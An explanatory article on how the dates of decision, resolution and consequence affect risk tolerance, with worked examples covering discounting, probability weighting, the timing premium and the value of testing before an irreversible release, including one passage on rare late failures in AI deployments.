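# Risk tolerance when the outcome of a risk is known only after deployment

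## Three dates in a risky decision: choice, resolution and consequence

Risk tolerance is how much risk a person accepts for a given gain. Economists and psychologists measure it by offering people a safer and a riskier option and seeing which they choose. They call each option a lottery, meaning a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. A coin bet, a job offer and a new drug are all lotteries in this sense. In a textbook lottery such as the coin bet, the analyst treats the choice, the coin landing and the payment as happening at the same moment.

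In practice, these events can be years apart, so it helps to name each one. The decision date is when the person chooses. The resolution date is when the outcome becomes known. The consequence date is when the outcome affects someone. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, built a formal theory for people who distinguish lotteries by when their uncertainty resolves. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risk Preferences* (Huang, 2020), an unpublished student paper, illustrates the distinction with two lotteries that both pay tomorrow, one decided by a coin flipped today and the other by a coin flipped tomorrow. The odds, amount and payment date are the same, and only the resolution date differs.

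It is not obvious that this should change how much risk anyone accepts, but the question has some practical importance. *Risk in Time* (Epper and Fehr-Duda, 2024) points out that the largest decisions in life, such as choosing a line of business or a spouse, tend to combine risk with delay.

### Cases in which the dates come apart

The predictive test for Huntington's disease separates the dates about as cleanly as real life allows. Huntington's is an inherited brain disease that no existing treatment slows. According to Massey and McLauchlan (2024), in *Huntington's disease*, each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and symptoms typically start in middle age. A blood test can give a healthy adult of twenty-five the answer decades before that. Nobody in this position chose the risk, and the test does nothing to the disease. What the person chooses is the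 resolution date. (Chance settled the matter at conception. The resolution date concerns when people find out, which may be long after the dice have fallen.)

Fewer than 20% of people at risk in the UK ask for the test, which Massey and McLauchlan attribute mainly to the lack of a treatment. Some people may also decline for practical reasons, because a positive result has implications for relatives and British insurers may ask about it when someone wants more than £500,000 of cover. The low uptake therefore may not simply reflect a preference for finding out later.

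The harm from diethylstilbestrol (DES) both occurred and became known long after doctors prescribed it. They prescribed this synthetic estrogen from 1938 to 1971 to prevent miscarriage and premature labor. The case report *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab* cites an estimate that 2 to 4 million pregnant women took it or a similar drug. Roughly 1 in 750 of the daughters exposed in the womb developed a rare vaginal cancer. *Cancer of the vagina* (2021) notes that most cases linked to the drug appeared between the ages of 14 and 22. A doctor who prescribed DES in 1950 could therefore hardly have seen a resulting cancer before the mid-1960s.

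The waiting also has no clear end. The case report mentions diagnoses as late as age 55, and White, Weir and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*, went back to the cancer registries because earlier work had suggested that the raised risk lasts into adulthood. An exposed woman's uncertainty therefore shrinks a little with each healthy year. For the prescribers, the first consequences arrived before anyone knew which outcome the drug had produced. Doctors noticed a cluster of young patients in the 1960s, but researchers described the link to DES only in 1971.

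The gaps between the three dates vary from one investment to another. Someone who buys a ten-year corporate bond may learn in the third year that the company is bankrupt, years before the repayment is due. Huang mentions futures contracts, in which people commit today to a delivery on a fixed future date. Researchers can also create a delay between choice and resolution. In *Investment, Resolution of Risk, and the Role of Affect*, participants risked their own money, and when resolution was delayed, they waited two days for the outcome while the experimenters measured their emotions.

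Leaving aside oddities like the DES cluster, the dates can fall in three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Resolution date | Consequence date | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything now | At the decision | At the decision | A coin flip for cash on the table |
| Early news, late consequence | At the decision or soon after | Later | A promotion settled today, with the higher salary some years off |
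| Late news, late consequence | Later | Later | A DES prescription |

*Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty* (Ergin and Sarver, 2015) uses the example of a promotion. An employee who learns today that she will earn much more in a few years can save less now, or borrow. If she has to wait for the news, spending more now is a gamble, because she may end up with debts and no raise. Early news helps her plan, so we can't infer anything about her taste for risk from the fact that she wants it.

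Suppose next that she has no savings and cannot borrow, so she cannot act on the news. In Kreps and Porteus's model, she may still care when it arrives. Ergin and Sarver call this an intrinsic preference, but they caution that she may be acting on the news in a way the analyst does not see, such as buying a different car or preparing herself mentally. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) partly address this problem by asking about future consumption instead of future income, because early news of income helps a person plan, while early news of a consumption level she can no longer change does not.

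Early news also rarely removes all the uncertainty. The employer may go out of business before the higher salary starts. Epper and Fehr-Duda use the term "survival risk" for the chance that something unrelated prevents a promised outcome. This risk resolves fully only on the consequence date.

### One lottery, worked through

An experiment in *Risk aversion in the present and the future* (Noussair and Wu, 2006) illustrates the basic measures. Students at Emory University made ten choices between option A, which pays $10 or $8, and option B, which pays $19.25 or $0.50. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both options and rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. A sensible student therefore starts with A and switches to B at some point.

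The expected value of an option is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. When the chance of the higher prize is 50%, A's expected value is $9.00 and B's is $9.88. A risk-neutral person cares only about expected value, so he picks A in the first four choices and B from the fifth onward.

Most people want some compensation for taking a risk. Their preferences are usually described by expected utility, which converts each amount into utility, a number for how much the amount is worth to the person, and then averages the utilities. If each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, the person is risk averse, which means that they value a lottery at less than its expected value. For example, if utility is the square root of the amount, option B at 50% has an expected utility of (√19.25 + √0.50) / 2, or about 2.55. A sure $6.49 has the same utility, so it is B's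 certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person values exactly as much as the lottery.

| Chance of higher prize | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Certainty equivalent of A | Certainty equivalent of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $8.80 | $8.00 | $8.77 | $4.75 |
| 50% | $9.00 | $9.88 | $8.97 | $6.49 |
| 60% | $9.20 | $11.75 | $9.17 | $8.50 |
| 70% | $9.40 | $13.63 | $9.38 | $10.78 |

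The person with square-root utility chooses A through the 60% row and switches to B at 70%, so he makes six safe choices, compared with four for a risk-neutral person. The students in Noussair and Wu's main treatment averaged 5.43 safe choices, between the two, when the lottery was resolved and paid the same day.

Delay affects the value of an option through the discount factor, the number by which a person multiplies the value of a future outcome to get its value today. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, an outcome one year away is worth 95% of its full value, and one ten years away about 60% (0.95 to the tenth power). If both options pay out in a year, then at a 50% chance discounting lowers B's expected utility from 2.55 to 2.42 and A's from 3.00 to 2.85. Both fall by the same proportion, so discounting alone doesn't change this person's preference for A.

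### Optimism, pessimism and insensitivity

Expected utility weights each outcome by its stated probability, but people often choose as if that probability were larger or smaller. This is called probability weighting, and the weight an outcome receives in the choice is its decision weight. A person can weight probabilities this way without being mistaken about the odds. For example, someone can know that a coin is fair and still choose as if it came up heads 40% of the time. Wu's *Anxiety and Decision Making with Delayed Resolution of Uncertainty* (1999) offers one interpretation, in which the weights show how much attention a person gives to particular outcomes.

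Optimism here means giving the better outcome more weight than its probability warrants, and pessimism means giving it less. The weights add up to one, so an optimist also gives the worse outcome too little weight. Insensitivity means reacting too weakly to differences in the middle of the probability scale, so that a 30% chance and a 60% chance feel more alike than they should. An insensitive person still reacts strongly at the ends of the scale, where the steps from impossible to barely possible and from nearly certain to certain feel large. Such a person therefore gives small chances too much weight and large ones too little.

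Pessimism is easy to confuse with risk aversion that comes from utility. A person who values every dollar equally may still treat a 50% chance as if it were 40%. On the 50% row, he compares $8.80 with $8.00 and picks A, just as the square-root person does. An observer needs several choices, at different probabilities and prizes, to tell the two apart.

Delaying the consequence of a risk and delaying its resolution seem to have opposite effects on how optimistic people are about it. Abdellaoui, Diecidue and Öncüler (2011), in *Risk Preferences at Different Time Periods*, found that people were more risk tolerant toward delayed lotteries and traced the whole effect to optimism about probabilities, with utility hardly changing. Kemel and Paraschiv (2023), in *Risking the future?*, also found more optimism when the consequences came later, in a design that controlled for the timing of resolution.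 The experiments in *Temporal Risk Resolution* kept the payment date fixed and varied only the resolution date. Later resolution made people more pessimistic about winning and less sensitive to the probabilities. Noussair and Wu, in their main treatment, compared a lottery resolved and paid the same day with one resolved and paid three months later. Because both dates change, any difference they find combines the two effects.

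### A release with a rare and late loss

These lotteries involve modest sums and fairly ordinary probabilities. A tail risk, a very improbable outcome with very large losses, is harder to judge. An optimist plays the disaster down, while someone who is insensitive to probability gives it more weight than its tiny probability deserves. A lottery over $19.25 can't show which tendency is stronger in a given person.

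Suppose a company can release a product that brings a benefit of 1 now but has a small probability of causing a loss of 1,000 several years later. Both numbers are in units of utility, so the 1,000 already includes any extra aversion to large losses. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 0.1 and the release has a net expected value of 0.9. At 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 1, which cancels the benefit. At 1 in 100, the expected loss is 10 and the net expected value is −9, so releasing the product is a very bad decision, even though 99 times out of 100 the company would come out ahead and the release would look like a success.

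Experience corrects such errors slowly. A company that makes a hundred separate releases, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, has about a 90% chance of never seeing one. A clean record therefore does little to show whether the true chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

Discounting also affects the release differently from the students' lotteries. Noussair and Wu paid every prize of a given lottery on the same date, but in the release the benefit comes now and any loss comes later, so discounting reduces only the loss. If the loss is ten years away and the discount factor is 0.95 a year, the loss of 1,000 counts as about 600, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of it no longer cancels the benefit. A manager who goes ahead at those odds may be discounting the tenth year, may be optimistic about the probability, or may expect to have left the company by then. The decision to release doesn't show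 which reason applies. The risk limit, which is the highest probability at which a consistent decision maker would still go ahead, depends on how much of the discounting one accepts.

In this example, the company normally learns the outcome when the loss occurs, so both the news and the consequence come late. An inspection in the second year could bring the resolution date forward. If the company can still withdraw the product then, early news is very useful to it, for the same reason that early news of a promotion is useful to the employee.

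The release of an AI system can follow this pattern. Customers and revenue arrive within days, while a dangerous flaw may do no harm until an unusual combination of instructions, tools and circumstances triggers it, possibly one that never arose in testing. The flaw is present at release, as the Huntington's mutation is present from birth, but the developer does not know about it. Rare failures matter when a system is heavily used, because a failure that occurs once in a hundred million requests will occur about ten times in a billion. What the developer can do after discovering the flaw depends on how it released the system. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off, but nobody can recall the copies of a model whose weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are public. Most failures of AI systems do not follow this pattern. Users notice a chatbot's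 bad arithmetic the same afternoon, for example, and the developer corrects it. The pattern applies to failures that are both rare and severe, where the developer collects the benefit long before anyone can tell whether the release was a mistake.

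## What a consistent decision maker does with a delayed risk

Economists usually model a consistent decision maker with discounted expected utility, which multiplies expected utility by a discount factor for each year of delay. Such a person uses the same utility function for every option and keeps to her plans unless she learns something new. The examples below use illustrative numbers, and their calculations come from a study only where one is named.

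### A delay that both options share

Suppose options A and B both pay out in T years, and d is the yearly discount factor. Each option is worth d^T times its expected utility today. Since d^T is positive and the same for both, it cancels, and a consistent decision maker prefers B only if its expected utility is higher, just as she would if both paid out today. This holds for any delay and any degree of impatience, so in Noussair and Wu's ten choices a consistent student should switch from A to B at the same row whether the money comes today or in three months.

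Survival risk also cancels out of the comparison. If there is a 10% chance that the experimenters never pay, each option is worth 90% of its old expected utility plus 10% of the utility of getting nothing. The first part shrinks by the same proportion for both options, and the second part is the same for both. This works only if the chance of not getting paid is the same for both options and does not depend on which prize comes up.

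A certainty equivalent needs a date as well as an amount. When the chance of the higher prize is 50%, the person with square-root utility values option B the same as a sure $6.49 paid on the same day as the lottery, whenever that day is. The sum he would accept today instead of B in a year is only $5.86, because 0.95 × 2.55 is 2.42 and the square of 2.42 is 5.86. The drop is due entirely to impatience, but an observer who ignored the dates would conclude that the delay had made him more cautious.

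The date the outcome becomes known also makes no difference, provided that nobody can act on the information. Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014), in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, describe a person whose consumption is certain for two periods and then stays either high or low for good, depending on a coin toss. The coin can be tossed in period 1 or period 2. Under discounted expected utility, both versions are worth half the utility of the high path plus half the utility of the low one, so she should not care when the coin is tossed.

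This all assumes her circumstances are the same on both dates. Suppose the man with square-root utility expects to have another $100 to spend when the prize arrives. On the 50% row, option B is then worth a sure $9.67 to him and option A $9.00, so he picks B, although he would pick A without the $100. A student who expects to earn a salary soon can therefore take more risk with later money than with money today without being inconsistent.

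### Benefits now and harm later

The cancellation fails when the delay applies to only part of an option, as in the product release with a late loss. If the release brings a benefit B now and, with probability q, causes a loss L in T years, its value today is

B − q × d^T × L.

Setting this to zero and solving for q gives the risk limit:

q* = B / (d^T × L).

With the earlier benefit of 1 and loss of 1,000, the limit is 0.10% if the loss is immediate. If the loss is ten years away and the company discounts at 5% a year, d is 1/1.05, or about 0.952, and d^10 is about 0.614. The loss then counts as 614, and the limit rises to 0.16%. The company now accepts a risk about 60% higher, although neither its utility function nor its view of the probability has changed.

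| Delay before the loss | No discounting | 1% a year | 3% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.16% |
| 30 years | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.43% |
| 50 years | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.44% | 1.15% |

The formula contains the consequence date but not the resolution date. If the company discovers in the second year that the loss will occur in the tenth, and can do nothing about it, the limit is still 0.16%. If the benefit also arrives in ten years, d^T cancels again and the limit returns to 0.10%.

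The choice of discount rate matters most for long delays, where the results become hard to accept. At 5% a year, the limit passes 100% when the delay exceeds about 142 years. With a delay that long, the company could go ahead with a release that was certain to cause the loss of 1,000, for a benefit of 1 today.

That may be tolerable if the loss is money, since a small sum invested today could cover a large bill in 142 years, but it is much less tolerable if the loss is deaths. People discount money because it earns interest, and because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who is richer. Neither reason makes a death in ten years less bad for the person who dies. If the company discounts money but not deaths, the limit for a loss consisting entirely of deaths stays at 0.10% however long the delay. If 600 of the 1,000 units represent deaths and 400 represent money, a ten-year delay shrinks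 only the 400, to about 246, and the limit is 1/846, or about 0.12%.

The best argument for discounting deaths anyway is about budgets. Suppose a fixed sum can prevent one death today, or can grow at 5% a year and prevent 1.63 deaths in ten years. Someone who counts every death equally would put off the spending, and ten years later would have the same reason to put it off again. Discounting deaths at the same rate as money removes this problem. But the argument is about when to spend money on saving lives, and it supports a riskier release only if the company actually sets the benefit aside to prevent deaths later.

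A different reason for discounting does apply to deaths, which is that the harm may never happen. The product might go out of use first, or someone might find a remedy. If there is a 1% chance each year that something like this removes the danger, there is about a 90% chance that the danger remains after ten years, and the limit rises from 0.10% to 0.11%. Including this possibility in the probability q is cleaner than including it in the discount factor, because one can then ask for evidence about it.

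### Uncertainty that gets in the way of planning

Learning the outcome late can also make a risk worse, as it did for the employee waiting to hear about a promotion. Suppose she can save and borrow freely and pays no interest on what she borrows. She earns $100,000 this year, and next year she will earn either $100,000 or $300,000, with equal probability. She has square-root utility in each year and does not discount next year.

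If she learns the outcome today, she splits her money evenly and spends either $100,000 or $200,000 a year, depending on the outcome. If she learns it next year, she has to choose this year's spending before she knows. Her best choice is about $127,000, which leaves either $73,000 or $273,000 for next year. In both cases she is worse off than if she had split the same total evenly. She would give up about 2.8% of her spending in each year to learn the outcome today.

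The date of the news also changes how much risk she accepts. The uncertain salary is worth as much to her as a sure $191,000 next year if the news comes early, but only about $183,000 if it comes late. If another employer offers her a guaranteed $187,000, she should turn it down when the promotion decision comes today and accept it when the decision comes next year. Her utility function is the same in both cases, though an observer who saw only these two choices might think she had become more risk averse.

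People who obey expected utility in their choices over consumption need not obey it when they rank uncertain incomes, because two incomes with the same amounts and probabilities can differ in value if the person learns the outcome of one earlier. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, credits this observation to Mossin (1969), Drèze and Modigliani (1972), and Spence and Zeckhauser (1972).

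Epstein shows that learning the outcome of a risk earlier and facing a smaller risk can push today's decisions in different directions, even though a risk-averse person welcomes both. In his model of saving, for example, whether earlier resolution leads people to spend less in the first period depends on the details of their utility.

Organisations have planning costs too. A company that may face a large bill in ten years has to hold reserves or buy insurance until then, even if the bill never comes. This makes the release less valuable, which lowers the risk limit and so counteracts the increase that comes from discounting the loss.

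### Caring about the date of the news itself

In all the cases so far, the resolution date matters only because someone can use the news. In the model of Kreps and Porteus, the date can matter even when no one can use it. Their approach is now called recursive utility, because a person values the future by working backwards. She starts with the last period, reduces its uncertain value to a single number, combines that number with the consumption of the period before, and repeats this until she reaches today. The resolution date determines the step at which she averages over the possible outcomes.

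*An Arrow-Pratt Theory of Preference for Early Resolution of Uncertainty* (Ai, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) reduces the question to one comparison. Suppose that only the outcome in period 2 is uncertain. Let v measure how good that outcome is, and let f convert v into its value as seen from period 1. If the decision maker learns the outcome in period 1, she knows v when she applies f, so today the prospect is worth the average of f(v), written E[f(v)]. If she learns it only in period 2, she has to apply f to the average of v, so the prospect is worth f(E[v]).

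Let v be 0 or 1 with equal chances, and let f(v) be v squared. Early resolution is worth the average of 0 and 1, which is 0.5. Late resolution is worth the square of 0.5, which is 0.25, so she prefers to know early. This is because v squared is convex, meaning that its graph bends upward, and the average of a convex function's values is always at least as high as its value at the average. If f were the square root, which bends downward, early resolution would still be worth 0.5, but late resolution would be worth about 0.71. If f were a straight line, as in discounted expected utility, the two would be equal.

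Whether f bends upward depends on how a person's dislike of risk compares with her dislike of uneven consumption over time, meaning much in one year and little in the next. Economists describe the second attitude by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is high for people who readily move consumption from one year to another when they gain by it. In the usual version of discounted expected utility, a single number governs both attitudes, so anyone who strongly dislikes risk must also strongly dislike uneven consumption. Epstein and Zin's 1989 version of recursive utility uses a separate number for each attitude. In that version, as Epstein and colleagues explain, a person prefers early resolution exactly when her relative risk aversion is greater than one divided by the elasticity.

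*Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?* (Lu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes two lotteries that both pay 5 in period 1 and then either 10 or 0 in period 2. They differ only in whether the person learns the second amount in period 1 or in period 2. The table gives the sure amount in period 2 that each of three people would value as much as the gamble, if all three have Epstein–Zin preferences, do not discount and consider 10 and 0 equally likely.

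| Person | Relative risk aversion | One divided by the elasticity | Worth of the gamble, early news | Worth of the gamble, late news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana dislikes risk but does not mind uneven years | 0.5 | 0 | 4.33 | 2.50 |
| Ben dislikes both equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Chloe does not mind risk but dislikes uneven years | 0 | 0.5 | 3.59 | 5.00 |

Since Ana does not mind uneven years, she simply adds the two periods together when there is no risk. With early news, she faces a gamble between totals of 15 and 5. The average of their square roots is 3.05, which corresponds to a sure total of 9.33, or 4.33 on top of the 5 she gets anyway. With late news, she has to value the gamble between 10 and 0 by itself, and it is worth only 2.50 to her. Early news helps her because the sure 5 cushions the gamble. (In her case f(v) is the square root of 5 + v², which is convex.)

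Chloe prefers to learn the outcome late because she can then value the second period at its average, 5, which equals the first. If she learned it early, she would face two unequal periods whichever way the gamble went. Ben satisfies discounted expected utility, so he doesn't care when he learns the outcome.

If all three could take a sure 3 in period 2 instead of the gamble, Ana would gamble when the news comes early and take the sure amount when it comes late. Ben would always take the sure amount, and Chloe would always gamble. So under recursive utility, a consistent person has a reason to change her risk tolerance when only the resolution date changes, but she could become more or less tolerant.

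### How much early news would be worth

Finance researchers have used Epstein–Zin preferences mostly to explain asset prices, such as why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds. They typically set both risk aversion and the elasticity above 1, which implies that investors prefer early resolution. Epstein and colleagues worked out how strong that preference would have to be.

Suppose a person is uncertain about her future consumption and will learn it month by month. The timing premium is the largest share of her consumption, now and in every later period, that she would give up to have all the uncertainty resolved next month, even though she could not use the information to change anything. It equals 1 − U/U*, where U is her utility if the risk resolves gradually and U* is her utility if it all resolves next month.

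The best-known case is the long-run risks model of Bansal and Yaron (2004), in which economic growth can stay high or low for long stretches. Epstein and colleagues calculate that a person with a relative risk aversion of 10 and an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 1.5 would have a timing premium of 31%, meaning she would give up 31% of her consumption to learn the outcome early. She would give up 57% to remove the risk entirely, so learning the outcome early is worth more than half as much to her as removing the risk.

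Persistence accounts for much of the 31%. If each month's growth is independent of the previous month's, the premium is 9.5% for the same two preference numbers. Epstein and colleagues find a similar pattern in models with rare economic disasters. Barro's parameters, under which the chance of disaster is constant, imply a premium of 18%. Wachter's, under which the chance drifts up and down, imply 42%. Removing the drift from Wachter's model lowers the premium to 22%.

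*Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty* (Meissner and Pfeiffer, 2017) reports another estimate, 17%, and attributes it to simulations that Petrosky-Nadeau and coauthors ran in 2015. The simulated economy produces its own disasters. *Endogenous Disasters* (Petrosky-Nadeau, Zhang and Kuehn, 2018) describes how this can happen. After a run of bad shocks, wages stay relatively high, profits shrink, hiring costs do not fall to match, and firms stop creating jobs.

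These percentages follow from numbers that researchers chose to match asset prices or build a model economy, not from measurements of anyone's behaviour. Epstein and colleagues think the percentages are implausibly high, and ask why anyone should give up a quarter of lifetime consumption for information she cannot use. They admit this is an appeal to intuition, but they knew of no market or experimental evidence on the size of the premium. Meissner and Pfeiffer's later laboratory measurement, over a few weeks, was far lower.

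Anxiety about waiting cannot explain the 31%. If waiting is itself unpleasant, a person's willingness to bear a given risk will change as the resolution date approaches, and she may abandon a plan she made earlier. Recursive utility rules out such reversals. Epstein and colleagues suspect that people who imagine the offer and name a high price may be thinking of the worry it would spare them, in which case their answers overstate the premium the model can explain.

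The high premium may instead be a side effect of the mathematics. Epstein–Zin preferences use only two numbers to describe risk aversion, willingness to shift consumption over time, and the preference for early news. Choosing the first two therefore fixes the third, whether or not the result is realistic. According to *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2019), no existing model can in general describe a decision maker who has separate attitudes to time and risk, plans consistently, and is indifferent to when the risk is resolved. The paper does find conditions under which one alternative model can do so for saving and investment decisions.

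Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compares a single coin flip that fixes all future consumption with a fresh flip in every period. The single flip brings all the news at once, but separate flips let good and bad periods offset each other. He finds a similar problem here, since the standard parameters imply that people would pay an unreasonably high price to remove the persistence a single flip creates. He suggests a more flexible utility function that partly separates risk aversion from the preference for early news.

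Lu and colleagues also found some evidence that a real decision maker preferred to learn outcomes late. They reanalysed the decisions of Harold Zuercher, a manager who chose each month whether to replace the engines of his buses. Replacing an engine costs money at once but resolves the uncertainty about its failure sooner than keeping it. His choices fit a preference for late resolution better than indifference. They also imply that he would have exchanged the uncertainty about monthly mileage for a sure $120 a month, compared with $61.60 if he was indifferent to timing. Because this is one man and the result depends on the model of his costs and revenues, it mainly shows that the assumption about timing can greatly affect estimates of risk tolerance.

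Lu and colleagues suggest that the preference for early or late news may depend on what is at stake. People may want early news when the possible outcomes are all fairly good, while someone who may have a fatal disease may prefer to hear later. If so, a timing premium that fits ordinary consumption may have the wrong sign for a catastrophe. A company also probably should not let its managers' feelings about waiting affect how much risk it imposes on other people.

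### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

The case for waiting is much stronger when the news can change the decision. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, argued that a decision maker who expects to learn more should be reluctant to do something she cannot undo. Epstein's 1980 paper includes a short proof. Later information is useless to someone who has made an irreversible choice, so the prospect of learning more adds nothing to the value of that choice. If she keeps her options open, better information may help and cannot hurt, since she can ignore it. So if keeping her options open was the better choice when she expected to learn little, it is still the better choice when she expects to learn more.

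Epstein extends the argument to choices that are only partly irreversible. In his example, a planner can turn farmland into highways but cannot turn highways back into farmland, and she does not yet know how useful each will be. The more she expects to learn before her next decision, the less land she should pave now. Epstein proves this for a narrower class of utility functions than the basic result covers. Information has this effect only if it could lead her to act differently. If she would stop building after either of two reports, being able to tell them apart makes no difference.

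To see how much waiting can be worth, suppose a company can release a product that brings a benefit of 1 a year for ten years but has a 0.5% chance of a hidden flaw that will cause a loss of 1,000. The company cannot withdraw the product after release, and we ignore discounting for simplicity. The expected value of releasing now is 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 5.

Alternatively, the company can spend a year on a test that catches 80% of flaws and never raises a false alarm. This leaves nine years of benefit at most. The test has a 0.4% chance of finding a flaw, in which case the company drops the product. The product has a 99.6% chance of passing, which includes a 0.1% chance that the test missed a flaw. Waiting is therefore worth 0.996 × 9 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about 7.96.

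The company loses a year of benefit by waiting but reduces an expected loss of 5 by four-fifths. Even if the test caught only 21% of flaws, waiting would be slightly better than releasing now. If it caught 80% but also wrongly rejected one sound product in ten, waiting would be worth about 7.07.

| Chance of a flaw | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting, then releasing if the test finds nothing | Best choice |
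|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 9.50 | 8.90 | Release now |
| 0.5% | 5.00 | 7.96 | Wait for the test |
| 2% | −10.00 | 4.86 | Wait for the test |
| 5% | −40.00 | −1.36 | Do not release |

With a total benefit of 10, the risk limit for an immediate release is 10/1,000, or 1%. This limit compares releasing now with never releasing. If a useful test is available, the company should release immediately only if the chance of a flaw is below about 0.13%. A product with a 0.5% chance of a flaw is within the 1% limit, but the company should not release it yet, because waiting for the test is worth more. The test also makes some products acceptable that would be too risky to release untested. For example, a product with a 2% chance of a flaw is worth releasing only if it passes.

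Waiting is valuable here because the company cannot take the product back. Suppose instead that it can withdraw the product at any time, and that the flaw does no harm in the first year. It can then release now, run the test while customers use the product, and withdraw it if the test finds a flaw. This is worth about 8.96, exactly one year of benefit more than waiting. If the flaw can do harm in the first year, the advantage of releasing now shrinks, and once the chance of such harm is above 25%, the company should test first even though it could withdraw the product.

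## Models in which delay changes how risk is weighed

Survival risk cancels out in a choice between two equally delayed options only if the decision maker takes probabilities at face value. If she overweights or underweights them, even a small doubt about whether the money will arrive can change which option she prefers, although the doubt applies to both. Epper and Fehr-Duda base their theory of delay and risk on this effect, starting from Halevy's (2008) work on impatience. They assume that no future payment is completely certain and that people value certainty more than expected utility allows.

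### The common-ratio pattern

Most people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. Most also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, this also divides both expected utilities by four, so nobody who maximizes expected utility can prefer the $3,000 in one case and the $4,000 in the other. Epper and Fehr-Duda take the example from Kahneman and Tversky, who based it on one by Allais.

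One explanation is disappointment. Someone who passes up a sure $3,000 and then loses the gamble will feel terrible, whereas someone who had only a 20% chance of winning never really expected to win.

Probability weighting can reproduce the pattern if the weighting function w is subproportional. This means that when p is larger than q, and r is any number between 0 and 1,

w(p) / w(q) > w(r × p) / w(r × q).

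In words, if both probabilities shrink by the same factor, their weights move closer together in proportion. A standard example is a curve from Prelec (1998),

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.5),

where ln is the natural logarithm. It gives certainty a weight of 1 and an 80% chance a weight of only 0.62, but it gives chances of 25% and 20% the similar weights of 0.31 and 0.28. A person who uses this curve and values every dollar equally treats the 80% chance of $4,000 as worth $2,494, so she takes the sure $3,000. In the second choice, the gamble on $4,000 is worth $1,125 to her and the gamble on $3,000 only $924.

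### Why survival risk no longer cancels

Take a lottery that pays a high prize with probability p and a low prize otherwise. In rank-dependent utility, the standard theory of choice with probability weighting, the high prize receives the weight w(p) and the low prize receives the rest. If u is the utility function, the lottery is worth

u(low) + w(p) × [u(high) − u(low)].

Now let the lottery resolve and pay t periods from today, and let s be the chance in each period that nothing prevents the payment. The chance of receiving any prize is s^t, and the chance of receiving the high one is p × s^t. With the utility of nothing set to zero, and leaving aside ordinary impatience, the lottery is worth

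w(s^t) × u(low) + w(p × s^t) × [u(high) − u(low)].

Dividing the whole expression by w(s^t) gives the original formula again, except that w(p) has become

w(p × s^t) / w(s^t).

An observer who knows only the stated probabilities will read this ratio as the person's probability weight and attribute the factor w(s^t) to impatience. In expected utility, w(p) = p, so survival risk cancels and the ratio is p. If w is subproportional, the ratio is larger than w(p), which follows from applying the definition to the probabilities 1 and p, with s^t as the factor that shrinks them. The person therefore looks more optimistic about the delayed lottery.

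The reason is that the low prize carried extra weight in the choice when it was the guaranteed minimum. Once the payment itself is in doubt, the worst outcome is getting nothing, and the low prize falls in the middle.

The table uses Prelec's curve with s = 0.8 and t = 2, the values in one of Epper and Fehr-Duda's illustrations. These values imply a 36% chance that the payment never arrives.

| Stated chance of the high prize | Weight today | Weight when delayed |
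|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.117 | 0.206 |
| 50% | 0.435 | 0.671 |
| 99% | 0.905 | 0.993 |

The weight rises by the largest proportion when the chance of the high prize is small. In Noussair and Wu's ten choices, a person with these weights who values every dollar equally would make five safe choices if the lottery paid today but only one if it paid two periods later.

The last row of the table matters most for rare disasters. If the low prize has a 1% chance, she gives it a decision weight of 0.095 today and 0.0075 after the delay. The first weight is almost ten times the stated probability, and the second is three-quarters of it.

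Even a small survival risk can have this effect. If the total chance of not getting paid were only 1%, the low prize's weight would already fall to 0.041. The curve is very steep just below certainty, so the first small doubt causes much of the drop.

The result holds only if she combines the lottery and the chance of not getting paid into one set of outcomes before weighting them. If she instead weighted the lottery first and then discounted it for the chance of not getting paid, the weight on the high prize would stay at w(p), and she would look more impatient but no more tolerant of risk.

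### Evidence that people doubt future payments

Some of the best evidence that people treat delay as a form of uncertainty comes from choices between earlier and later payments. Keren and Roelofsma (1995) found that 82% of people chose 100 guilders now over 110 guilders in four weeks, but only 39% chose the earlier payment when each had a 50% chance of arriving. A simple dislike of waiting would not explain this drop, because the wait was the same in both cases. The drop makes sense if people prefer the immediate payment because it is certain, since making it uncertain removes that advantage.

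Epper and Fehr-Duda also checked whether one set of preferences could fit several published experiments. They fixed the curve, the utility function and the rate of impatience, and let only the survival probability vary. The best-fitting values ranged from 0.825 to 0.947 a year. Islam and coauthors ran a separate experiment to estimate this probability and found an average of 0.934.

Epper and Fehr-Duda consider these values plausible, but 0.825 seems high. It means that students behaved as if a university payment due in a year had more than a one in six chance of never arriving. The estimate may also reflect other reasons for treating the future differently from the present.

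In a survey of 282 people in German-speaking Switzerland, about 24% said that worries such as the money not arriving had influenced their choices between earlier and later payments. These people discounted future money more heavily than the others but valued lotteries without a delay about the same. Their estimated survival probability averaged 0.770, compared with 0.873 for the others.

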